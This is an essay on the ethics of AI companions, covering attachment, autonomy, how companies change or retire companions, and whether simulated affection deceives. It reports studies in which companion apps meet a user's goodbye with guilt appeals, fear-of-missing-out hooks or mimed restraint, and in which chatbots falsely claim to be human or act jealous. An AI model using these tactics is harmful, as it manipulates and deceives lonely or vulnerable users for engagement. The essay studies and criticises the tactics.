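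Fiction shows that people can love what they know to be unreal, but not that doing so is as safe with a companion as with a book. Unlike Anna Karenina, a companion replies to the user, remembers their divorce and advises them about their sister, and its story has no set ending. Its fiction is about the user's own life, so the user may act on it, and the company can rewrite the character while the user is still attached to it.

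In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott criticises the UK principles of robotics for dismissing robot companions as toys for people who can't keep an animal. He thinks a robot could be both a tool and a companion, a category that usually covers people and animals. Pets show that a good bond needn't be equal, since an owner decides almost everything about a dog's life. But a child's stuffed rabbit is closer to a robot than a dog is, because a dog is glad to see its owner, while the rabbit comforts without feeling anything. Few people think the rabbit's maker did wrong. Elder advises designers to avoid robots that could fool a confused patient, and considers a seal a good choice because hardly anyone has met a real one.

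### The user as a performer

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, gives the user a larger part than the debate so far, which treats the user as either fooled by the machine or not. He is responding to Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who compared computer interfaces to stage magic and thought a magician may create an illusion as long as he doesn't claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh thinks this comparison leaves the audience passive, whereas someone talking to a companion writes half the dialogue and decides what the exchange means. In his view, the designer, machine and user create the performance together, and the two humans share responsibility for it.

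He would therefore ask which performances are good, for whom and with what results, rather than whether the affection is real. The answers could differ between people. For instance, he suggests we might accept stories of friendship with robots for adults but not for young children.

Coeckelbergh's support for allowing attachment is more cautious than it first appears. He thinks there are good arguments that machines perform love badly, and he objects when makers claim that a machine has emotions. His view also divides responsibility between users and companies too easily. A user who invents her own character and steers its stories is a co-author, but she doesn't know which replies the company trained the system to prefer. Some users also want to know whether their companion cares about them, and telling them that the performance is good doesn't answer that question.

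### The right to choose

People who think these bonds are foolish can still believe that adults should be free to form them. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) developed an ethical framework for a European project that adapted a household robot, Care-O-bot, for frail people living alone. They list six values that the design should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that when these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety.

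Sorell and Draper argue that an older person is "no less an adult" than anyone else. If a 45-year-old man starts seeing someone his family dislikes, they may complain, but the decision is his, even if his daughter cooks his meals. They argue that the same is true at 80, unless he can no longer make such decisions. An older woman may prefer a week of bruises to using a walking frame. She may also choose whom to see, or choose to be alone if she dislikes all the available company.

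Sorell and Draper compare a companion robot to the paid companion of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England, who lived in an employer's home as something between a friend and a servant. That bond was also one-sided, since the employer's wishes counted for far more. The comparison is useful because people could value such company while knowing it was paid for.

Sorell and Draper state most of the argument's limits themselves. It applies only to people with sound judgement, and not when a choice threatens serious injury. They also allow some features that users don't much like, if these have a therapeutic purpose, designers have consulted older people and the robot adapts to the individual. For example, a robot might show displeasure when its owner is rude, to help maintain the owner's social skills. So a designer could in principle defend a less affectionate companion on similar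 grounds.

A right to choose an AI companion is mainly a reason to oppose laws that would stop informed adults from having one, and to favour settings that users control. It also supports honesty about the product, because people have not chosen freely if the maker misled them. It does not oblige any company to make companions.

### When the alternative is nobody

Many users don't have the good friends that critics often compare companions with. Ryland cites the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who proposed during the Covid-19 pandemic that designers build robot friends for isolated older people. For someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, it matters little that a companion is worse than a friend, as long as it is better than having no company. Trials can test whether it is.

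Sparrow and Sparrow reply that institutions help decide what the alternative is. A council that buys companions and then cuts home visits has itself created the choice between a machine and nobody. Danaher considers a version of this worry in the IEET essay and calls it fanciful to think that anyone would force older people to deal only with robots. He overlooks the likely route, which is that a care home leaves staff vacancies unfilled until residents deal mostly with robots. He also argues that robotic help could put older people on a more equal footing with their carers. This may be true of a robot that lifts and carries, but it is hard to see how a chatbot would do it.

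Sorell and Draper acknowledge that assistive technology has sometimes reduced visits by carers, and say it is not always easy to tell whether remote care must increase isolation. They doubt Care-O-bot is worth its price, and suggest simpler robots combined with regular video calls might do more for lonely people.

Researchers could test Sparrow and Sparrow's worry that companions will reduce human contact. They could choose by lot which care homes get companions now and which get them in three years, and record staff hours per resident, minutes of conversation and family visits in both groups. If human contact fell in the homes with companions and held steady in the others, the worry would be justified. The study would have to run through several annual budgets, because managers are unlikely to cut staff in the first months of a trial. For people living at home, researchers could compare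 human contact in areas where councils pay for companions and areas where they don't.

### A housebound user and a colder companion

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has an illness that keeps her indoors. She has talked to an AI companion most evenings for two years, knows that it is software and looks forward to the conversations. Its maker now tells her that the next version will drop its affectionate language and forget what she has told it, to discourage users from becoming attached.

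If Danaher's main argument is right, the company is about to damage a friendship and needs a very good reason. If only his fallback argument holds, she is losing something pleasant and useful, as she would if her club closed. The company should take that loss into account, but ordinary reasons could outweigh it. Ryland's account falls in between, because the new version could still share activities with her but would offer less empathy, so the friendship would be weaker.

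If the companion is seen as fiction, the change is like a new author taking over a favourite series. But readers still have the old books, while she loses the old companion unless the company keeps it running. On Coeckelbergh's view, she can also complain that she helped create the character and the company is rewriting it without her. The company should at least ask her how the change would affect her life.

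Sorell and Draper's framework would leave the decision to her unless the companion was doing her serious harm. The company might answer that it can't tell her apart from dependent users. That is a reason to make the colder version the default, but the company could still let adults switch the warmth and memory back on.

One argument for allowing attachment depends on how a user would otherwise spend her evenings. If she has nobody else to talk to, a companion designed to discourage attachment protects no human relationship and leaves her with less company. If her council stopped sending a weekly visitor because she had the companion, she has a real grievance against the council, but changing the companion's design would not bring the visitor back.

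## The case for permitting attachment but removing what exploits it

A company worried about a housebound user could keep her companion's warmth and memory and remove only the features that work against her. On this intermediate view, a bond with an AI companion can be good for someone, but some of the ways companies use that bond are wrong. Supporters disagree about how to identify those uses.

### Feelings that fit the machine

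In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that AI systems should prompt emotional reactions in users that suit the systems' capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. They assume that a being has moral status if it can feel pleasure and pain and act on its own desires, although their policy would also work with other accounts of moral status.

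Designers can break the policy by leading users to care too much or too little about a system, or to feel the wrong emotion toward it. A parent treats a chatbot as having more at stake than it does if they buy luxury features for it with money their child needs for emergency dental care. Users might care too little if a company put a mind like a human's into a plain box that could only print a request to confirm its deletion. Even people who knew what was inside might delete it for a trivial reason. A company would prompt the wrong emotion if it trained a miserable assistant to seem delighted with a 168-hour working week.

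Nobody knows for certain which systems, if any, have moral status, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo think a system's design should convey that uncertainty. A model could tell users that experts disagree and explain why, a practice close to the one Suleyman criticises at Anthropic. Designers could also add faces and voices in proportion to the chance that a system has moral status. If it probably has goals but probably has no feelings, its design should suggest goals and not feelings, rather than suggest that it is half a person. Where users tend to overestimate a chatbot, designers can tone down its human-like cues to compensate. Schwitzgebel and Sebo leave open whether designers may go further and make a system seem less than it is, on the grounds that overestimating it would be more dangerous than underestimating it.

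Under the policy, designers should avoid prompting strong emotions towards systems that are unlikely to have interests of their own, which seems to rule out a companion that people love. But Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that attachment to stuffed animals and fictional characters can be healthy, and object mainly when it leads people to make the wrong sacrifices or grieve too much. They also exempt fiction and role-play, provided the user's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

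The housebound woman doesn't fit this exemption neatly, since she would still miss her companion the next month. But she can grieve for what she has lost without thinking the companion has lost anything, so her grief need not involve a mistake about its moral status. The policy gives much stronger grounds for objecting to a companion that tells her it will suffer without her.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo would probably let companies sell misaligned companions to adults if the labels were clear, but not to children. They add that a company can deserve moral criticism for a legal product.

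### What the relationship does to the user

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Arianna Manzini and colleagues (2024) start from the relationship rather than the machine's status. They ask what makes relationships between people appropriate, and identify four values, which are benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. By these values, a relationship with an AI assistant goes wrong if it harms the user emotionally or physically, limits their personal development, or exploits their emotional dependence. It also goes wrong if the user depends on the assistant for practical needs that its developer isn't adequately committed to meeting. Attachment itself is not on this list, but a company could fail users in the last way by closing a service they had organised their lives around.

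Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, work at the level of single features. They analyse four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly, and trace each one back to possible causes, such as training for engagement, and forward to possible harms, such as lost autonomy. The four main traits are:

- No natural endpoint. The companion never moves away or dies, so the user has to end the relationship.
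- Vulnerability to closure. The company can withdraw the product at any time.
- Attachment anxiety. The companion acts needy or jealous. One Replika user reported that theirs had said several times that it preferred them not to date anyone else.
- A tendency to make users protective. The companion expresses fear or suffering, and people try to shield it.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the causal links are hypotheses for other researchers to test, but their definition of harm is useful even without the links. A companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would be without it, or than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. So a companion that acts jealous may harm a lonely man even if it cheers him up, if a less jealous one would have cheered him up just as much and left him free to date. Showing that a product is better than nothing therefore doesn't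 fully defend it. The definition also makes harm very easy to find, because people can nearly always imagine a better design.

### Seeking comfort and giving care

De Freitas instead asks whether a feature plays on the user's wish to receive comfort or to give care. If a companion says it will be lonely, a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need them.

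De Freitas would keep the steady availability, validation and empathetic replies that support a secure bond. He would remove simulated distress and guilt appeals, along with the abrupt updates and erratic responses to crises that make a companion unreliable. He also suggests that companions may displace other people because users give the AI the care they would have given to a friend. Older people who have lost the relatives or pets they looked after may be especially susceptible, and so may adolescents.

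Some evidence suggests that people do feel such obligations. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who asked how their companion would go on if they could no longer talk to her, and who had avoided her for about a day since thinking of this. They also cite an experiment in which participants left a small robot on more often when it objected fearfully to being turned off. Many gave compassion as their reason.

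Designers can sometimes relieve the obligation users feel toward a companion without ending the bond. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died when children neglected them, which upset the children. Others grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion's story could have a similarly happy ending.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The best evidence that companies use such features comes from an audit of how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two of the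 researchers classified the replies to the goodbye.

Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, gave none. De Freitas's 2026 paper leaves out Flourish and describes an audit of five apps that all used the tactics. The widely quoted average of 37% also excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

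De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of goodbyes on the five apps | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
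| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 13% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Guilt ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 8% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 7% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 6% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Mimed restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 5% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
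| Ignoring the goodbye | 1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Only the fear-of-missing-out reply produced the study's often-reported 14-fold increase in engagement, which counts messages and starts from a base of about one message for every four people. That reply kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer than the neutral reply did, and the guilt appeal kept them 26 seconds longer. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the others invited an answer, so some of the effect may be what any question would produce. A control group that received a harmless question would have shown how much.

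However, enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the fear-of-missing-out test with 1,160 people, the tactic raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. In the first experiment, some of the extra messages came from angry people telling the chatbot off. The researchers coded conversations from participants who wrote back, and three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one assured a pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

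Market pressure is unlikely to remove the most effective tactic, the reply that plays on users' fear of missing out. Replies that used guilt or acted out restraining the user made people much more willing to quit the app, but this one did not. Teaching people to recognize the tactic may help a little, since HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people from leaving when they sense an intent to manipulate them.

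The audit also has limits. It tested only new conversations, so it doesn't show what long-standing users meet when they say goodbye. Many users never say goodbye, and only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish included one, although the share rose above half in very long conversations. The audit also doesn't show whether developers wrote the tactics deliberately or the models picked them up in training. Character.ai offers a character called "possessive boyfriend", and a user who chose him may see having their arm grabbed as part of the story. The exemption for role-play matters here, but it can't excuse a character who won't let the user stop role-playing.

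De Freitas cites the audit as direct evidence for the caregiving account, but the experiments provide weaker support. Guilt explained none of the effects, and the guilt appeal kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked best and expressed no distress. A rule against simulated distress would not cover that reply, but a rule against obstructing users who try to leave, which some lawmakers have adopted, might. Still, people who have talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes have little reason to feel responsible for it, and someone who has talked to one for two years may respond very differently.

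De Freitas makes two predictions that could settle this. First, if researchers increase people's attachment to a companion, for instance by personalising it, appeals to look after it will keep them using it longer. Second, feeling responsible for a companion will partly explain why some users withdraw from people, even after researchers account for the comfort the companion gives them.

He presented both predictions as untested in 2026. In the closest earlier result, chatting for 15 minutes rather than 5 before the goodbye made no difference. But that experiment used the fear-of-missing-out reply, and ten extra minutes is hardly enough time to form a bond. Researchers could test the first prediction properly by adding a step to a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues. After four weeks with a warm or cold model, participants would receive either a neutral or a pleading reply to their last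 goodbye.

### When a company changes or closes a companion

Users can also lose a companion because its maker alters it. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay without warning for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject".

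De Freitas and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment in *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026). In an earlier version of the paper, they used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from Replika communities. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share had fallen by about 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023. The rise, which lasted nearly a month, was therefore probably a reaction to this particular change.

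The published study also covers August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both that change and Replika's caused a backlash, but De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users, used more language suggesting poor mental health and more often said that the companion was entirely gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to use language suggesting poor mental health and to want the old version back.

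Surveys suggest that Replika users reacted more strongly because they felt closer to their companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 of them to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. Replika scored above a close friend on all three, and only a close family member scored higher. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character.

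These results show that some users experience an update as a loss, but not how many do. People who post on a forum are probably more invested than those who don't, and some of the anger may have been about losing a paid feature. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey in which users who thought their Replika's identity had changed mourned more. That fits the explanation De Freitas and colleagues prefer, though very upset users may also be more likely to say that the companion is no longer the same.

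When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI made the old model available again in response, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Some people had moved their companions to the new model, but one user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5".

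A company that invites people to bond with its product plausibly owes them more when a companion ends than a spreadsheet maker owes its users when it discontinues a product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that no platform has deliberately designed how its companions end. The paper's recommendations, as *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?* summarises them, include advance notice, a gradual wind-down and chat records that users can take away and read. Companies could do all of this cheaply.

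Researchers disagree about whether users should get the old companion back. Replika let existing users return to the earlier version in March 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues expected such an offer to reduce mourning, because users would no longer think the original was lost. *"Death" of a Chatbot* instead advises companies to help people move on to new activities and relationships, and not to encourage repeated attempts to revive an old chatbot. The communication researcher Jaime Banks found that most people coped with losing a companion by saving its persona and recreating it on another platform. If companies offered both a proper ending and a usable export, users could choose whether to move on or recreate the companion.

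Ru (2026) argues in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that when companies update a companion rather than discontinue it, they should protect whatever makes it seem the same individual to its user. Depending on the relationship, this might be its voice, its habits or the history they share. Ru also thinks that whether users take part in a change may affect whether they still recognise the companion afterwards. Nobody has yet tested this theory on long relationships with robots, but it gives companies a practical reason to ask users what they most want to keep.

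A duty to preserve a companion can't be absolute. Knox and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. No company should have to keep a version like that running. Preservation also costs money, which a failing company won't have, so Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to pay for the servers or a contractual promise to release the code. Replika had a good reason to act quickly for children, but it could have given adults outside Italy some warning.

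### Whether the line holds

The intermediate view depends on separating the features that exploit a bond from those that create it, and critics can reply that they are often the same features. Warmth, memory and constant availability make a companion comforting, but also hard to leave. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a more relationship-seeking model produced more separation distress, even without messages pleading with users not to leave.

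Even supporters of this view disagree about which of these features are harmful. De Freitas would keep constant availability and validation because they support a secure bond. Knox and colleagues warn that constant availability makes it hard to end a relationship in a healthy way. They also list unconditional friendliness as potentially harmful, partly for the reason Turkle gives. They accept that the features that make companions effective can also do harm.

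The objection is much weaker when applied to the farewell tactics. Flourish worked without them, and the experiments found no gain in enjoyment, so users would lose very little if companies removed them. Users would also lose very little if companies stopped changing a companion's character overnight when they could have given notice.

Many cases fall between warmth and exploitation. "I missed you today" is warm, but it is false if the companion feels nothing, and it may make the user feel guilty for having been out. A list of banned phrases couldn't settle such cases, because the same sentence can comfort one user and make another feel unable to leave.

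Regulators could look at what the company trains and rewards the system to do. A company that measures success by minutes of use has a reason to keep whatever makes people stay, including features they would rather not have. It would have less reason to do so if it measured success by asking users a month later whether they were glad they had spent the time. Users can misjudge this, especially if they are dependent on the system, but their answers would help show when its warmth has started to harm them.

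## Do human-like cues deceive, and does disclosure help?

When an AI companion says "I missed you today," the user may take it as a pleasantry, and the company may never have meant anyone to believe it. Whether this is deception depends on the definition, which may require a false belief, an intention to create one, or neither.

### What counts as deception

As Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) report in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sorell and Draper think, in a later paper, that a robot deceives only if its makers intentionally lead people to believe it is a real person or animal. Paro, the robot seal, doesn't meet this test, because it can comfort someone without anyone trying to pass it off as a living seal. They also think deception in robotics is wrong only if it manipulates people into serving the deceiver's interests.

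Sharkey and Sharkey disagree on both points. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, and argue that deception can happen without anyone intending it. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but it deceives birds without meaning to because it has the markings of the monarch, which they avoid. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, and some of them try to feed the doll or give up their own bed for it, though the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe that it loves them, whatever its designers intended.

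This definition drops the intention but keeps the false belief. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) instead defines a robot as deceptive when it uses words or a human-like cue in a way that violates the norms people associate with that signal, and doing so serves some ulterior end of the robot or a third party. The norms vary with the situation. If a friend asks what you thought of their poem, saying that it must have taken a lot of work dodges the question but follows the ordinary rules of politeness.

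The two definitions differ when a user sees through the signal. Suppose a companion pretends to be frightened so that its user will renew a subscription, but the user isn't fooled. Nobody has been deceived under the Sharkeys' definition, but the pretence is still deceptive under Danaher's. The Sharkeys' definition is better for finding out whether a user has a false belief that needs correcting, and Danaher's is better for deciding whether a company has done something suspect.

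### Three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about:

- External state deception is a falsehood about the outside world. A medical robot might exaggerate an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception is a signal that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as affection.
- Hidden state deception conceals something the robot really has. In one example, a robot turns its eyes away from its owner while a concealed camera keeps recording.

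He thinks the ordinary rules about lying apply when a robot says something false about the outside world, so a robot may tell any white lie that a human carer may tell.

More controversially, he argues that simulated feeling usually isn't deception. He holds, as he does about robot friendship, that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, so a display of affection isn't false merely because a machine produces it. His claim is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings are. The behaviour must also be consistent and reasonably complete. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but following someone around the room and describing their clothes would be better evidence.

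Prvulovich's objection applies here too, since a model trained on human writing would produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt anything. Many companions also fail Danaher's test. A chatbot that describes a walk on the beach and later says it has no body is inconsistent, so he should count the story as deceptive. His argument works best for a companion that is consistently affectionate and doesn't invent a life story.

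Danaher considers concealment much worse, because it can amount to betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something from a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Companies market companions as friends and design them to build this kind of history with the user. If the companion then secretly works against the user, it betrays them in a way that a website's tracking software does not.

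Danaher thinks this argument requires accepting that simulated affection can be genuine, because in his view a fake relationship would leave nothing to betray. But people can betray a trust they won by pretending. A man who courts a widow for her money betrays her even though he never loved her, and pretending to love her makes it worse. Critics of simulated feeling can therefore agree with Danaher about concealment without accepting the rest of his theory. The legal duty of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients is another possible basis for the argument, but Danaher points out that such duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships.

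A chatbot can conceal what it stores, who can read it and what the company has trained it to achieve. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, a piece for Britain's Foundation for Information Policy Research, warns that its vast collection of intimate conversations might now be sold or licensed. Someone who told a character about their drinking probably didn't expect that conversation to become an asset for creditors. If the terms of service allowed this, the company may not have legally hidden anything, but the friendly conversation would still have misled users about who could read what they said.

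Members of the public share some of Danaher's judgements. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories, each written to represent one of Danaher's kinds of deception.

| Story | Kind | Share who called it deceptive | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | External | 55% | 62 | 23 |
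| A robot working in a shop complains that it will be sore tomorrow | Superficial | 55% | 60 | −39 |
| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house | Hidden | 73% | 78 | −75 |

Participants agreed with Danaher that concealment is the worst of the three, but they didn't share his tolerance of simulated feeling. Most called it deceptive, and on average they disapproved of it. However, each kind of deception was tested with only one story, and the stories differ in other ways. Secret filming in a bedroom would anger people whoever did it, and the lie about the husband spares someone pain. The shop robot's complaint led a colleague to stop the robot's work and find someone else to help her, a very different situation from a companion telling a lonely person that it cares.

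Participants also judged whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. Only 20% of those who read about the filming thought nobody else had been, and most of the others blamed the owner of the house. For the shop robot's fake soreness, 75% thought nobody else had been deceptive. If people react to companions the same way, they may rarely hold a company responsible for the feelings its product simulates, even though Sparrow thinks the company deserves most of the blame.

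### When deception might be acceptable

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever the robot's maker intended. They don't object to robots that entertain an audience, and they accept that an illusion can help someone. They worry that people who think a robot cares about them may neglect other people, confide too much or buy what it recommends. They also worry that people who overestimate what a robot understands may put it in charge of a classroom or a frail patient.

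*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also judges deception by its effects on the person deceived, and argues that the long-term effects deserve more attention. This approach avoids having to prove what a company intended, which is often impossible when hundreds of people worked on a product. But it requires knowing those effects, and Sharkey and Sharkey admit that much of what they say about children is speculative. They suggest putting the burden of proof on makers, as with medicines. Robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people would be prohibited until their makers had shown convincingly that the robots benefit users.

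Matthias (2015), in *Robot Lies in Health Care*, starts from the problem that patients often misunderstand how robots work. He thinks a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it doesn't feel love, and that its makers can foresee this deception without intending it. But he argues that such deception is sometimes permissible and occasionally called for. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, summarise his four conditions: the deception should serve the patient's best interests, increase their autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent.

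Transparent deception, which sounds like a contradiction, could mean that the patient can find out the truth by asking, or that family and staff know exactly what the robot is doing and why. The autonomy condition is stricter than it looks, because it rules out a lie that merely keeps someone quiet.

#### An adult who knows what the companion is

The housebound woman who knows her companion is software has no false belief about what she is talking to. Sorell and Draper would say nobody has deceived her, and Coeckelbergh would add that she helps create the performance. The Sharkeys also accept that people can enjoy an illusion while knowing it is one.

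Users who know that their companion isn't human may still be much less certain that it doesn't care. Most of the Replika users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) were deeply involved emotionally but remained ambivalent about what their companion was. Knowing that someone had built it made them reluctant to grant it deeper human qualities, but many still described a connection as strong as those they had with people.

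She may also know very little about what the company does with her conversations, and for a user like her, concealment is a more serious worry than the companion's kind words.

#### A person with dementia and a robot seal

People with dementia sometimes mistake a robot animal for a live one. One professional interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* had seen this happen and wondered whether it was deception. A doctor who took pride in being honest felt that using such robots meant deceiving people. Other interviewees noted that the robot's shape could mislead a patient even if nobody called it a pet.

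Carers already face this problem without robots. Cox and colleagues explain that carers are usually advised to keep people with early dementia in touch with reality, for instance by telling them the date and their relatives' names. As dementia progresses, such corrections can cause distress. If a resident asks for a parent who died decades ago, a carer may answer that the parent is coming tomorrow. Professionals call this therapeutic lying, which means lying for the patient's benefit and not for the carer's convenience.

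The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the carer often benefits too. Cox and colleagues note that staff shortages cause some of the deception in nursing homes, and they cite Norwegian research in which carers used white lies, distraction and even threats to get residents to cooperate. A robot seal that calms a frightened woman may meet the best-interests condition. If the home gives it to her because nobody has time to sit with her, the seal may still be better than nothing, but the home can't present it as simply in her interest.

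By Matthias's conditions, the seal is easiest to defend when staff don't claim it is alive, her family knows about it and she can put it down whenever she likes. It is harder to see how the seal increases her autonomy, unless being calmer lets her take part in decisions or avoid a sedative. Cox and colleagues also cite a study of nursing homes in which people worried about deception beforehand, but most became comfortable with robot pets after seeing them in use. The worry may have been exaggerated, or people may just have got used to the practice.

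Telling her that the seal is a machine may do little good. She may forget within minutes, and repeating it could upset her or make her feel foolish. It would be reasonable to answer truthfully if she asks, and otherwise let her stroke the seal without comment. A talking robot that could invent its own lies would be much riskier, because it would have to judge how confused each person was, and if it misjudged, it could lie to someone who wanted the truth.

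#### A young child

Adults who give a child a robot pet may only want to amuse or teach the child, but Sharkey and Sharkey argue that its makers should foresee that the child will think it is alive, and that good intentions don't remove the makers' responsibility. They cite research in which toddlers at a day-care centre bonded with a robot over five months. Unlike a teddy bear, an internet-connected doll can send what a child says to a company, and the child may confide in it without understanding this.

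Their evidence of harm to children's development is much weaker. It comes from children in Romanian orphanages and from experiments on infant monkeys kept with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth, all of whom had lost nearly all normal care. The findings are a good reason not to leave a baby with a robot all day, but they are little guide to what happens when a child plays with one and is otherwise cared for normally.

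When the user is a young child, disclosure mainly helps the parents. A four-year-old can repeat that a toy robot is a machine and still think it gets sad when left in a cupboard. Parents can use accurate information about what the toy records and whether it tries to sell things.

#### A persona that says it is human

In November 2026, Phillips asked seven chatbots on five companion platforms whether they were human. Five said yes or came very close to it. One Character.AI character laughed and said yes, and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said he felt pain and joy. A Kindroid character claimed that it was born human and bleeds. A Nomi companion said it definitely thought it was human, but acknowledged being a Nomi when Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was AI. A Nastia chatbot described itself as "fully flesh and blood" and asked why Phillips had wondered.

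Of the other two, a second Nastia chatbot said that it was not quite human but felt "very much alive", and Pi said plainly that it was an AI. The two Nastia chatbots therefore contradicted each other on a question that a platform-wide rule could easily have settled.

These few exchanges can't show how often companions claim to be human, and some were part of a fiction. The Kindroid character and one on Character.AI both mentioned travelling through time, and few people would expect an Oscar Wilde character to say it was a language model. The Nastia reply is the most troubling because the quoted exchange contains no sign of a story. The companion also treated the question as odd, which could discourage a confused user from asking again.

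Under the Sharkeys' definition, a chatbot's false claim to be human deceives only the users who believe it. Danaher's theory gives a clearer objection, because the claim signals a body and a past that the chatbot lacks, conflicts with everything else known about the system, and hides that a company runs the conversation. Even Sorell and Draper would count the claim as deception if the company meant users to believe it.

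A platform could protect both role-play and honesty by training its characters to stay human within a story for as long as the user wants, but to say they are AI when the user sincerely asks. If the user's intent is unclear, the character should say it is an AI, since interrupting a story does much less harm than leaving someone with the false belief that they are talking to a person.

### What happens when people see an AI label

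In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a supportive reply and who the recipient was told had written it. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect of the label across nine studies with 6,282 participants in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. AI wrote the replies, but participants rated them as more empathetic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to humans. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also rated it lower. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, where it matters most whether the writer really has those feelings.

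These results give some support to Sparrow's claim that the value of affection depends on its object, since people who thought a machine had written the words valued the same words less. They also show what a company can gain by hiding that a reply comes from AI. The review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* discusses the counselling app Koko, which offered support from other users but delivered replies from a language model. Anyone who valued such a reply because they thought another person had taken the trouble to write it was mistaken, and a label would have corrected them.

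Most users of AI companions chose an AI and knew it from the start, so a label gives them no new information about who wrote the reply. The label also seems to make people feel less heard, but it doesn't remove the feeling entirely. De Freitas cites experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard.

### Whether reminders weaken attachment

Scheutz once suggested requiring robots to remind people continuously that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubted that this would prevent attachment and thought it might spoil the comfort some people get from robot pets. Lawmakers have since adopted milder versions for chatbots. New York, for example, requires companion platforms to remind users at least every three hours.

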